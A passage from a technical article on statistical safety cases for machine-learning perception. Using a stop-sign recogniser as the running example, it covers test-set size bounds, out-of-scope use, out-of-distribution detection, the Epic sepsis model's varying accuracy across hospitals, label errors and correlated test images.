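This margin depends on the confidence level and, much more, on the number of images. At 95% confidence, about 176 misses would be acceptable. With only 10,000 images and the original level of 99.99%, testers could accept at most 5 misses, or 1 in 2,000. With a million images they could accept about 1,835, or 1 in 545. A larger test set therefore lets developers prove a claim closer to the component's true miss rate.

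### A test without a single miss

If the component misses nothing, the sum shrinks to a single term, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − CL,

where CL is the confidence level. With p = 0.002 and CL = 0.9999, the smallest n that satisfies it is 4,601. So about 4,600 images without a miss support the same claim as 100,000 images with 148 misses. As a rule of thumb, the number of images needed is 9.2 divided by the target at this confidence level, and 3 divided by the target at 95%.

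The smaller test needs far fewer images, but only a very good component is likely to pass it. A component with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 1% chance of getting through 4,601 images without a miss. In the larger test it would miss about 100 signs and pass almost every time. Even a component that misses just 1 sign in 10,000 would fail the small test more than a third of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of images needed to nearly 5,900, but testers have to decide on this beforehand, because extending a test whenever the result disappoints weakens the stated confidence level.

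### What the bound takes for granted

The formula treats each image as an independent draw. But test images often come from video, and 20 frames of the same sign in the same light are far from independent. Suppose the 100,000 images show 5,000 signs in 20 frames each, and the component either recognises a sign in all its frames or misses it in all of them. Seven missed signs would be reported as 140 missed images, which is below 149. Counted by sign, 7 misses in 5,000 support the claim at a confidence level of only about 78%. The component would have to recognise all 5,000 signs to reach 99.99%. An assessor can check for this problem by asking how many different signs the test set contains.

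At this stage of their calculation, Kläs and colleagues also assume that the images are representative, correctly labelled and unseen, and that the car stays within the intended scope. If the images are unrepresentative, developers need to reweight them or collect more data, and if developers have already used the images, they need new ones. Part of the target has to be set aside for label errors and trips outside the scope.

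Finally, the test result applies only to the version of the component that was tested. Retraining can change the component's response to any image, including those it used to get right.

### Rates too low to test

A target of 0.002 is modest enough to demonstrate by testing. But by the same zero-failure formula, demonstrating the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for a whole car would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, even at a confidence level of only 95%. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and the manufacturer couldn't change the software during that time.

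Aviation faced this problem long before driverless cars did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a good estimate would require far more than one failure.

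Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They thought few real-time systems would benefit, partly because testers also have to determine whether each answer is right. A component that reads stop signs seems to fit the exception better than a flight control system, since a computer can process stored images quickly, but somebody has to collect and label those images. Showing that the component misses no more than one sign in a billion would take 9.2 billion images without a miss, and wrong labels would become the main problem long before testers reached that number.

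Fixing faults as they are found doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system whose developers corrected the software after failures. At the 40th failure, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those left cause failures only rarely, so each further gain in reliability takes more testing than the last. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give confidence that it hasn't.

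Very low targets can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour leaves about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also think software should not be exempt from numerical requirements when engineers set them for everything else. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets requirements this strict, even by combining test results with other kinds of evidence.

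Simulation has become the usual way to get more test hours. According to Ciuffo and colleagues in the 2024 guidance, it can produce valid estimates of collisions in a fraction of the time real driving would take, provided the simulated scenarios and the model of the system's limitations are accurate enough. This condition matters a lot at very low rates, because the people who build the simulation may not have thought of a situation that occurs once in ten million hours.

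The fault tree offers another way to handle an untestable rate, by breaking it into a handful of larger probabilities that engineers can measure separately. The weak point is multiplying them, which assumes that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that, at very low failure rates, experiments can't establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently. A similar difficulty applies to the camera and the map. To measure how often both fail on the same sign, engineers would have to observe many joint failures, which the design is supposed to make rare. They can do somewhat better by checking how many of the signs that the camera missed in testing are also absent from the map. With 148 missed signs, this would easily distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 from 1 in 100.

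## Scope compliance: estimating use outside the intended conditions

The test images in the stop-sign example come from German streets, so the test result holds for those streets. A safety case typically covers other places with a statement such as "the car drives only on public streets in Germany". In the calculation, this statement sets the probability of meeting a stop sign outside the intended scope to exactly zero.

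Kläs and colleagues accept an estimate of zero for use outside the intended conditions if someone can ensure, for example through organisational rules, that people use the component only as intended, and if the surroundings do not change. A shuttle on a fenced factory site where the operator puts up all the signs might meet both conditions. A private car meets neither, because its owner may drive it outside the intended area, for example to France, and the authorities may redesign the stop sign. The scenes around the signs also change over the years as new types of buildings and road users appear.

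### Putting the missing term back

Let p be the probability of an unflagged miss inside the scope, r the same probability outside it, and q the share of stop-sign images that come from outside. The overall probability of a miss is then

p(1 − q) + r · q.

The sentence about German streets deletes the second term. To restore it, an engineer needs a value for r. Since testers can't sample the outside, Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component fails every time it is out of scope. With r = 1 the bound becomes

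p(1 − q) + q.

This must not exceed the target T, which is 0.002 in the example. Solving for p gives the largest failure probability that the test may leave open:

p ≤ (T − q) / (1 − q).

If 1 image in 2,000 comes from outside the scope, q is 0.0005 and the limit for the test falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015. The denominator is so close to 1 that one can just subtract q from the target. The table shows how different values of q affect a test at the 99.99% confidence level, using the binomial calculation from the previous section.

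| Out-of-scope share q | Limit left for the test | Misses allowed in 100,000 images | Images needed if there are no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 148 | 4,600 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 106 | 6,100 |
| 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 64 | 9,200 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 25 | 18,400 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 0 | 92,000 |
| 0.0020 | 0 | none | no number is enough |

In the last row, out-of-scope use takes up the entire target. Even a component that never missed a German stop sign would fail to meet it. A larger test set wouldn't help, because images from German streets don't show how often the car is driven elsewhere. The developer would have to lower q, detect some of the out-of-scope cases, widen the scope, or change the car to tolerate more misses.

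### Estimating the out-of-scope share

The value of 0.0005 is assumed, but Kläs and colleagues describe how a developer could estimate one. Fleet data show where cars have been and what their cameras recorded, and past changes to traffic signs show how quickly signs go out of date. In their example, driving abroad accounts for half of q (0.00025) and everything else accounts for the other half.

The estimate has to use the same unit as the claim, images that show a stop sign, but fleet records are usually in kilometres or hours. If a neighbouring country has twice as many stop signs per kilometre, a car that drives 0.05% of its distance there meets about 0.1% of its stop signs there, so q is about twice the distance-based estimate.

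A fleet average can also hide a small group of cars with a much higher q. Suppose 1 car in 100 belongs to a commuter who meets 5% of their stop signs across the border, while the other 99 never leave Germany. The fleet average is 0.0005, which looks manageable, but q for the commuter is 0.05, or 25 times the entire target. A safety case that covers every owner would need a separate argument for such cars, or a check that stops the component from working abroad.

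Some of the data already exist. *Fahrleistungserhebung 2002* (2005), from Germany's federal highway research institute, the Bundesanstalt für Straßenwesen, surveyed vehicle owners to find out how far German-registered vehicles drive in Germany and abroad. Such a survey is a starting point, but it covers ordinary cars, and owners might take an automated car on different journeys. If the scope excludes snow or a certain type of road, weather records and digital maps show how common these are, but an engineer has to weight these figures by when and where people drive, since many drivers stay at home in heavy snow.

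Fleet records are also a sample, so any estimate from them needs its own confidence bound. By the zero-failure formula, about 18,400 stop signs with none outside the scope would support q ≤ 0.0005 at 99.99% confidence. This holds only if the encounters are independent, and encounters abroad are clustered, since one family on holiday in France may pass hundreds of stop signs in two weeks. The number of cars and journeys in the records therefore matters more than the number of signs.

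### Why the share grows after the test

Test images show the world as it was when they were taken, so Kläs and colleagues treat q as a function of time that only rises. In an invented example, driving abroad contributes a constant 0.00025 to q, and changes to signs and streets add 0.00025 each year. Then q is 0.0005 after one year and reaches the target of 0.002 after seven. A component whose test supports a failure probability of 0.001 would satisfy the claim for about three years. After that, the claim is no longer justified, even though nobody has changed the component or found a new fault in it.

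This gives the developer a date for the next test. New images that include the new signs bring those signs into the scope, and q drops again. The verbal version gives no such date, because "the car drives only on public streets in Germany" is still true in year seven.

The car can also change. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives ageing sensors as one reason the data a system receives may drift from the data its developers used. For example, a worn camera lens can make images of a familiar street look different from those in the developers' data. The developers could take test images with old cameras, or count old cameras as out of scope and include them in q.

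### Where experts have to fill the gap

Records provide little information about changes that have not happened yet, such as a new stop sign design. Kläs and colleagues want experts to estimate these, and to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. Structured methods for this typically ask each expert separately for a range and not just a best guess, and may first test the experts on questions with known answers.

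How the developer combines the experts' answers can decide whether the claim holds. If three experts put q at 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.003, the average is about 0.0012, which leaves 0.0008 for the test. If the developer uses the most pessimistic answer instead, the claim fails regardless of the test results. An assessor should therefore ask to see the separate answers as well as the combined figure.

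A test with 100,000 images can support a statement at 99.99% confidence, but hardly anyone can judge which value of q would turn out too low only once in 10,000 such judgements. In a safety case, a confidence level of 99.99% for the whole calculation is therefore probably too high. It would be more honest to give the confidence level for the test alone and to describe q as a cautious estimate by named people.

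### What the worst-case assumption costs

Assuming that the component always fails outside its scope is simple and safe, but it can greatly overestimate the failure probability. French stop signs look much like German ones. If the component recognised 19 out of 20 French signs, r would be 0.05 for driving in France, and these trips would add 0.0000125 to the failure probability. The worst-case assumption would add 0.00025, 20 times as much.

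A developer can recover that margin by collecting French images and testing the component on them, which makes France part of the scope. If all the driving abroad in the example were in France, q would fall to 0.00025 and the limit for the test would rise from 0.0015 to 0.00175. The rule is therefore best kept for conditions that nobody can sample. When conditions are merely untested, the developer can compare the margin lost under the rule with the cost of a test.

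The rule is also less cautious than it looks, because it covers only the component. In the fault tree from the previous section, a missed sign becomes dangerous only if the digital map lacks the sign too, which happens in 1 of 100 cases. Suppose the map covers only Germany. Abroad, the map then never helps, and the out-of-scope trips alone cause

0.00025 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷

deaths per hour at one stop sign an hour. That is more than the budget of 10⁻⁷ for the entire car, even though the component meets its target of 0.002. When engineers add q to a component's failure probability, they also need to check which of the car's other safeguards stop working at the same border.

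### Checks with a measurable effect

The car can also find out that it has left the scope and react, for example by handing over to the driver. If such a check catches a share d of the out-of-scope cases, only the rest count against the component:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − d).

The simplest check compares the car's GPS position with the German border. Kläs and colleagues assume that the check detects 99% of the cases in which the car is abroad. Since these cases make up half of all out-of-scope cases, d = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The undetected share falls from 0.0005 to about 0.00025, and the limit for the test rises from 0.0015 to almost 0.00175. In a test of 100,000 images, this allows about 127 misses instead of 106.

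Both inputs can be checked. The first comes from the same analysis as q, and an engineer can measure the second by driving across the border with a reference receiver. The calculation also shows that a better receiver would achieve little, since even a perfect position check has d = 0.5 because it can't detect a redesigned sign in Hamburg.

Other conditions can work in the same way if the scope defines them as quantities the car can measure. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a wrapper around the learned model that compares scope factors, such as GPS coordinates, with set boundaries and turns the result into a likelihood of being out of scope. Its example is a pedestrian detector whose scope is urban driving in Germany with pedestrians at most 25 metres away. A sensor can check the 25-metre limit,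 which would not be possible if the scope said only "pedestrians nearby".

A check is more useful if it gives early warning. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes monitoring variables that describe the road environment, the behaviour of the driving system, and the state of the vehicle, including tyre pressure. A statistical model then forecasts whether these will stay within the intended conditions over the next few time steps. A driver warned 30 seconds before a snowfield that the car can't handle snow has a better chance of taking over than one warned in the snow. But the forecast has its own error rate, which developers would have to measure before they could include it in d.

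### Can a detector learn what it has never seen?

Position checks work only for conditions that someone anticipated. For unanticipated conditions, developers use novelty detectors, which monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Kläs and colleagues would leave these detectors out of the calculation because there is no sample from outside the scope. Machine learning researchers have since studied a related question under the name "out-of-distribution detection".

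*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines the task mathematically. An algorithm is trained only on examples from inside the scope, then must sort a mixture of inside and outside inputs. The task is learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, for every combination of inside and outside distributions under consideration.

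If all combinations are possible, the task is not learnable. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from inside or outside the intended conditions. A photograph of a stop sign just inside Austria may be indistinguishable from one taken a kilometre away in Germany. In that case, the country cannot be determined from the pixels, but it can easily be determined with a GPS receiver.

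Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, the task is learnable for standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, so a guarantee that depends on finiteness is of no practical help with 100,000 images.

Out-of-distribution detection is still learnable under suitable conditions when inputs from outside the intended conditions differ clearly in content and style from those inside, as photographs of animals differ from handwritten digits. It may not be learnable when the two kinds of input resemble each other, and Fang and colleagues left a theory of such near cases as an open question. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to detectors that rank inputs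 by how familiar they look. They again concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish two kinds of learnability. In the stronger kind, a fixed number of examples is enough to reach a given accuracy for every inside and outside. In the weaker kind, the algorithm eventually reaches that accuracy, but the number of examples it needs can depend on the inside and outside. They proved that a lack of overlap doesn't guarantee even the weaker kind, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. A minimum distance between inside and outside does guarantee the weaker kind, and it guarantees the stronger kind if the inside is also limited in extent. Similar results hold if the probability density of the inside or the outside is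 smooth enough.

A safety case would need the stronger kind, because testers have to know when they have enough images. It would also need evidence for the minimum distance, but this distance depends on what lies outside the scope, and the original problem was a lack of evidence about that. An engineer could perhaps argue that house numbers are far from traffic signs, but the cases that matter most for a car, such as a slightly altered stop sign, are close to them.

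None of these theorems contradicts Kläs and colleagues, whose point was about measurement. A detector may work very well even if the engineer has no figure for d. But their scepticism goes too far for those conditions outside the intended scope that someone can name and sample. If a detector flags all of 1,000 independently sampled French stop signs, it catches at least 99.1% of such signs at a confidence level of 99.99%. The developer can use that figure just like the one for GPS, although it does not cover the next redesign of the German sign.

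### Guarantees against false alarms

Some recent detectors come with mathematical guarantees, so it is important to check which type of error they limit. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) presents a method that lets developers set a tolerable false-alarm rate using only in-scope data, and proves that the detector stays within it. Balancing false alarms against missed cases would require out-of-scope data. If the underlying model describes the in-scope data poorly, the detector misses more out-of-scope inputs, but its false-alarm rate stays the same.

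A guaranteed false-alarm rate is useful to a driver because it limits needless interventions. At a rate of 1%, a car that passes ten stop signs a day would brake or hand over needlessly about once every ten days. But it is the wrong guarantee for the failure calculation, because a device that flagged 1% of all images at random would also meet it while catching only 1% of the out-of-scope cases.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses the slightly different problem of detecting from unlabelled data that a model has started to perform worse in use. Under stated assumptions, its method keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen level when conditions have not become harmful. A manufacturer could use such a method to learn that q is growing faster than the experts expected and that the next test should come sooner. The method works on collections of inputs,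 so it can't prevent an error on the first unfamiliar sign a car encounters.

### Distance measures such as SafeML

SafeML, which Kläs and colleagues mention as an example of out-of-scope detection, also works on collections of inputs, comparing the data arriving in use with the training data. For each feature, such as brightness, it computes a curve for each dataset showing the share of values below any given level, then measures the distance between the two curves. According to *Keep your Distance* (2022), a larger distance tends to go with lower accuracy. The system collects inputs in a buffer, and an operator can step in if the distance exceeds a threshold.

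The method has spread quite widely. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists uses from detecting intruders in computer networks to inspecting wind turbine blades with drones, and notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method.

Fraunhofer IESE, where Kläs and colleagues work, has turned the distance into a score for scope compliance. The institute's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates the score on German traffic signs. The developers degraded half of a public collection of sign images with effects such as blur and fog, giving some images one defect and others both. They formed 1,500 batches of 50 images, measured the distance and error rate for each batch, and fitted a curve that converts distance into error rate. In use, the curve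 gives a score from 0 for familiar data to about 1 for very unfamiliar data.

Ten batches of ordinary traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00. In a second example, which used a person detector trained on everyday photographs, familiar batches scored at most 0.15, while street scenes from another dataset scored between 0.43 and 0.47. The gap is smaller in the second example because the two datasets have more in common, which fits the theory about near and far cases.

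These results don't supply a value for d, although they look good. Ten detections out of ten support a detection rate of only about 40% at the 99.99% confidence level, and only for house numbers. The score is also not the probability of being out of scope, because its scale comes from errors on artificially degraded images. A van that passes ten stop signs a day would need five days to fill a batch of 50 if each sign counted once, and one redesigned sign among the 50 would barely change the distance. SafeML seems better suited to showing that a region or season has changed than to catching the single image that causes an accident.

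### The sepsis model that moved to new hospitals

A sepsis warning model built by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, is a well-documented case of a medical model that gave worse results in new places. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted the model.

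In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the result as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised an alarm for nearly 1 in 5 patients, and only 12% of those patients went on to develop sepsis. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

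The difference can't all be attributed to the new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when doctors intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official criteria and excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) adds that the model did no better than chance on data from before any treatment or medical test. The model may therefore have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, a weakness it would have in any hospital.

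Later studies show that the model's performance also depends on the hospital. One covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. It found that the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives AUCs for individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72, and a pooled estimate of 0.65 from three studies.

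The clearest evidence comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which ran the original model at four health systems with the same definition of sepsis. The model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so different definitions can't explain the spread.

If someone had written a safety case for the model, the wording of its scope would have made a large difference. If the scope were "adult patients in American hospitals", every new hospital would be inside it and q would be zero. But the development data came from only three health systems. If the scope were those three systems, nearly all of the later use would be outside it, q would be close to 1, and the worst-case rule would leave no usable claim. The narrower scope fits the evidence better, because a scope can't be wider than the population that the test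 sample represents.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own patient data. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 encounters and found AUC values from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site. However, the alarm threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. At these settings, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally, in effect bringing that hospital into the scope. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

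## Data quality: carrying label errors and unrepresentative samples into the result

The stop-sign test relies on images that are unseen, representative and correctly labelled. Jöckel and colleagues derive these three requirements from the properties of a random sample. A safety case often covers each requirement with one reassuring sentence. If the images fail a requirement, the measured failure rate can be too low or too high. Engineers can bound some of these errors but not others.

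### Images the developers have used before

A safety case usually includes the statement "we kept the test data separate from the training data". If this is false, the component may do well on images it has memorised, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

Suppose a search for near-identical pictures shows that about 10% of the 100,000 test images were also in the training data. If the testers know which images leaked, they can remove them. If they know only the share, they can assume the worst case, that every recorded miss came from the other 90,000 images. For a target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, they could then accept about 131 misses instead of 148, provided that the leaked images are otherwise typical of the test set.

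Indirect use is harder to measure. If developers test 20 versions on the same images and release the best one, they have used the images to choose it, and its result is partly luck. If they fixed all 20 versions before the first test, they can correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability of 0.0001 by 20, which lowers the limit to about 140 misses. But developers usually look at one result before they build the next version, and no simple count covers all the versions they might have built. Using new images for the final test is more convincing than any correction.

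### How a wrong label hides a miss

The usual claim is that trained staff checked the labels, but their mistakes can distort the result in either direction. If an annotator marks a stop sign where there is none and the component correctly reports none, the test records a miss that never happened. If an annotator overlooks a sign half covered in snow and the component overlooks it too, the test records a correct answer, which is dangerous because it hides a real miss.

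Kläs and colleagues derive a bound for it. Let M be the event that the component really misses a sign, and R the event that the test records a miss. Every real miss is either recorded or not, so

P(M) = P(M and R) + P(M and not R).

The first term can't be larger than P(R), the failure rate according to the test data. A real miss goes unrecorded only if the label is wrong, so the second term can't be larger than the label fault rate f, the probability that a random image has a wrong label. Therefore

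P(M) ≤ P(R) + f.

For the earlier example of f = 0.001, Kläs and colleagues calculate that the component must miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 images, instead of fewer than 149.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every wrong label hides a miss. If wrong labels and misses were independent, the rate of hidden misses would be about 0.001 × 0.002, or 2 in a million, which is negligible. Kläs and colleagues reject the assumption of independence because images that are hard to label tend to be hard for the component as well. The true figure probably lies between 2 in a million and 1 in 1,000, and without further evidence a safety case has to use the upper end.

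This makes the claim impossible once f reaches 0.002, even if the test records no misses. Collecting more images with labels of the same quality wouldn't help. The developers would have to correct the labels or show that few of the errors hide a miss.

Developers can also recheck the recorded misses, of which there are at most a few hundred, and delete those caused by wrong labels. This is legitimate as long as the calculation keeps a term for misses wrongly recorded as passes, because rechecking the misses alone can only lower the miss count.

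### Label errors in well-known datasets

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, which is more than 16 times the entire stop-sign target.

Later audits examined object detection, where annotators must find objects as well as name them. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled two collections of street scenes, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. Experts then searched at least 500 images from each collection for unlabelled objects. The original annotators had missed 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes, 13.1% in COCO, 18.6% in Pascal VOC and 41.5% in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that its makers deliberately left unlabelled. Even among objects at least 40 pixels high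 that annotators could clearly identify, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Wrong names were rarer than missing objects, at roughly 1% to 4% in the experts' samples.

These are research collections, and a developer who labels a single type of sign for a safety test should make far fewer labelling errors. But the developer still needs fewer than 2 errors in 1,000 to have any margin under the pessimistic bound.

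Penquitt and colleagues also scored six detectors against the old and the new labels, using average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. All six scored higher with the new labels on Cityscapes and lower on COCO. On KITTI, YOLOv8-L's score fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Label errors can therefore make a component look better or worse than it is.

Software for finding wrong labels is of limited help. The best method on Cityscapes found 44% of the real errors, and only 28% of its suggestions were correct. Correcting the errors such a tool finds therefore leaves an unknown number in the data.

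### Rechecking a sample of the passes

The second term of the equation concerns only hidden misses, so testers can estimate these directly by sampling and ignore harmless label errors. They draw images at random from those that the test recorded as correct, and people label them again. If about 9,200 rechecked images contain no hidden miss, the zero-failure formula gives 99.99% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 images recorded as correct hides a miss. If the collection consists almost entirely of stop-sign images, this 0.001 can replace f. The claim could still hold even if 1 image in 100 were mislabelled, a rate at which the pessimistic bound could not support it.

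A sample is likely to contain no hidden misses only if they are very rare. If the true share is 3 in 10,000, a sample of 9,200 has only a 6% chance of containing none. Testers who plan from the start to recheck 50,000 images can accept up to 25 hidden misses and would almost certainly pass at that share, but they would have to relabel half of a 100,000-image test set.

The sample must come from images that can contain a hidden miss, which is a stop sign that both the annotator and the component failed to report. If testers keep only the images that annotators marked as stop signs, they discard these cases, so they have to sample from the wider collection.

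Suppose testers photographed junctions where a map lists a stop sign, and annotators found a sign in 100,000 images and none in another 10,000. To show that the annotators missed fewer than 1 in 1,000 stop-sign images, the testers have to establish that at most 1 in 100 of the 10,000 contains a sign. Rechecking about 920 of them and finding no missed signs would be enough. With ordinary street video, where 1 image in 50 contains a stop sign, the same conclusion would take about 450,000 checks.

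Audits in research papers can be far smaller. *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, a 2025 paper on an improved version of KITTI, reports that experts checked 200 random images and found two in which a pedestrian label was arguably missing. That is a good result for a research dataset, but at 99.99% confidence the upper bound on the share of images with a missing pedestrian label is almost 7%.

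### Annotators with the same blind spot

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the label fault rate from how often several annotators agree. This reveals mistakes that one annotator makes and another doesn't, but not mistakes they share. Suppose two annotators each overlook 1 sign in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook the same sign in 1 of 10,000 cases. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their mistakes, that would rise to about 11 in 10,000.

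*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines the same problem for pairs of automated perception systems. A second system reduces the testing effort as much as a fully independent one would, but only if the correlation between the two systems' failures is about as small as the failure probability. The paper adds that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature, and that anyone who relies on one has to demonstrate it by testing. The errors of annotators who look at the same snow-covered sign are also unlikely to be so weakly correlated.

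If annotators' judgements are correlated, adding more annotators helps less than it seems to. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a formula for repeated judgements by language models that also applies to people. N judgements with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, eleven annotators are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

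A shared blind spot weakens the audit, and a larger sample can't fix this. If the people who recheck the images recognise only half of the hidden misses, 9,200 clean images support a bound of 0.002, the whole target, instead of 0.001. If they recognise one in ten, the bound is 0.01. Testers can estimate the fraction they recognise by mixing in difficult images whose content is known from another source, such as a video frame taken closer to the sign.

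Auditors also shouldn't see the label they are checking. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggesting an answer raised its share of the votes by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 7 points in Pascal VOC, though not in KITTI.

### Many pictures of the same sign

Repeated pictures, such as the 20 video frames of each of 5,000 signs in the earlier example, don't necessarily push the measured failure rate up or down, but they make it less certain. Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the standard formula, which comes from survey research. With n images in groups of B,

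effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)).

Here ρ is the share of the total variation that is between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if a miss in one frame of a sign makes a miss in its other frames no more or less likely, and 1 if the component always gets all of a sign's frames right or all of them wrong. The table applies the formula to the 100,000 frames, for a target of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence.

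| Correlation ρ | Effective number of images | Misses allowed in 100,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 34,500 | about 113 |
| 0.5 | 9,500 | about 42 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 |

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) describes a set of 176 drone sequences made from 22 flight paths, each shown in eight versions. The correlations were high, at 0.68 and 0.83 for two measured properties of the motion, so the 176 sequences were worth about 31 independent ones for the first property and 26 for the second.

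An average correlation can also be misleading about the cases a safety engineer should worry about most. *The missing link* (2021) assumes that misses are independent in a worked safety case for detecting other cars, but acknowledges that this fails for unusual cars, because a component that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

The cautious solution is to count each group once. Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, calculate their main results per recording instead of per frame because neighbouring frames are related. For stop signs, the group could be the sign, the junction or the whole journey, and the choice can change the result greatly. If a camera fault spoils every picture from one car, even counting by junction overstates the amount of independent evidence.

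A less drastic option is to use the confidence intervals for grouped data in *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026), which are meant for deciding whether a model meets a required standard. They are valid for large samples but harder to apply to very good components. If a component misses nothing, its results don't vary, so the usual estimate of the standard error is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which covers small tests of language models, found no ready-made classical interval for grouped data that would work for such tests. Counting signs is the safer choice for a test without misses.

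### Does the mix of images match the streets?

The usual claim about representativeness is that the images cover all relevant conditions on German streets. The measured failure rate is too low if difficult conditions are too rare in the test set, and too high if the testers collected extra images of snow and fog. They can correct a known mismatch by weighting each condition by its share of real use, but they also have to show that no large mismatch remains.

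Testers can measure the mismatch with the total variation distance, D. For each condition, they take the absolute difference between its share of the test set and its share of real driving, then add up the differences and halve the sum. If the conditions are rain and no rain, a test set with 10% rain, for a region where 40% of encounters happen in rain, has D = (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

The distance gives a bound on the error. The failure probability in real use can differ from the one in the test by at most

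D × (highest failure probability in any condition − lowest).

With the earlier failure rates of 0.006 in rain and 0.001 in dry weather, the error is at most 0.3 × 0.005 = 0.0015. A tester who knows nothing about the failure rates under the separate conditions has to assume that the difference in the brackets is 1, and then D itself must not exceed the target.

By that standard, even a very small distance can be too large. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, calculate D as a range because nobody knows the exact mix of conditions in real driving. Their artificial example has 1,600 test scenarios and 32 combinations of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. D is between about 0.001 and 0.005, which they consider highly representative. Without failure rates for the separate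 combinations, a distance of 0.005 would be more than twice the stop-sign target.

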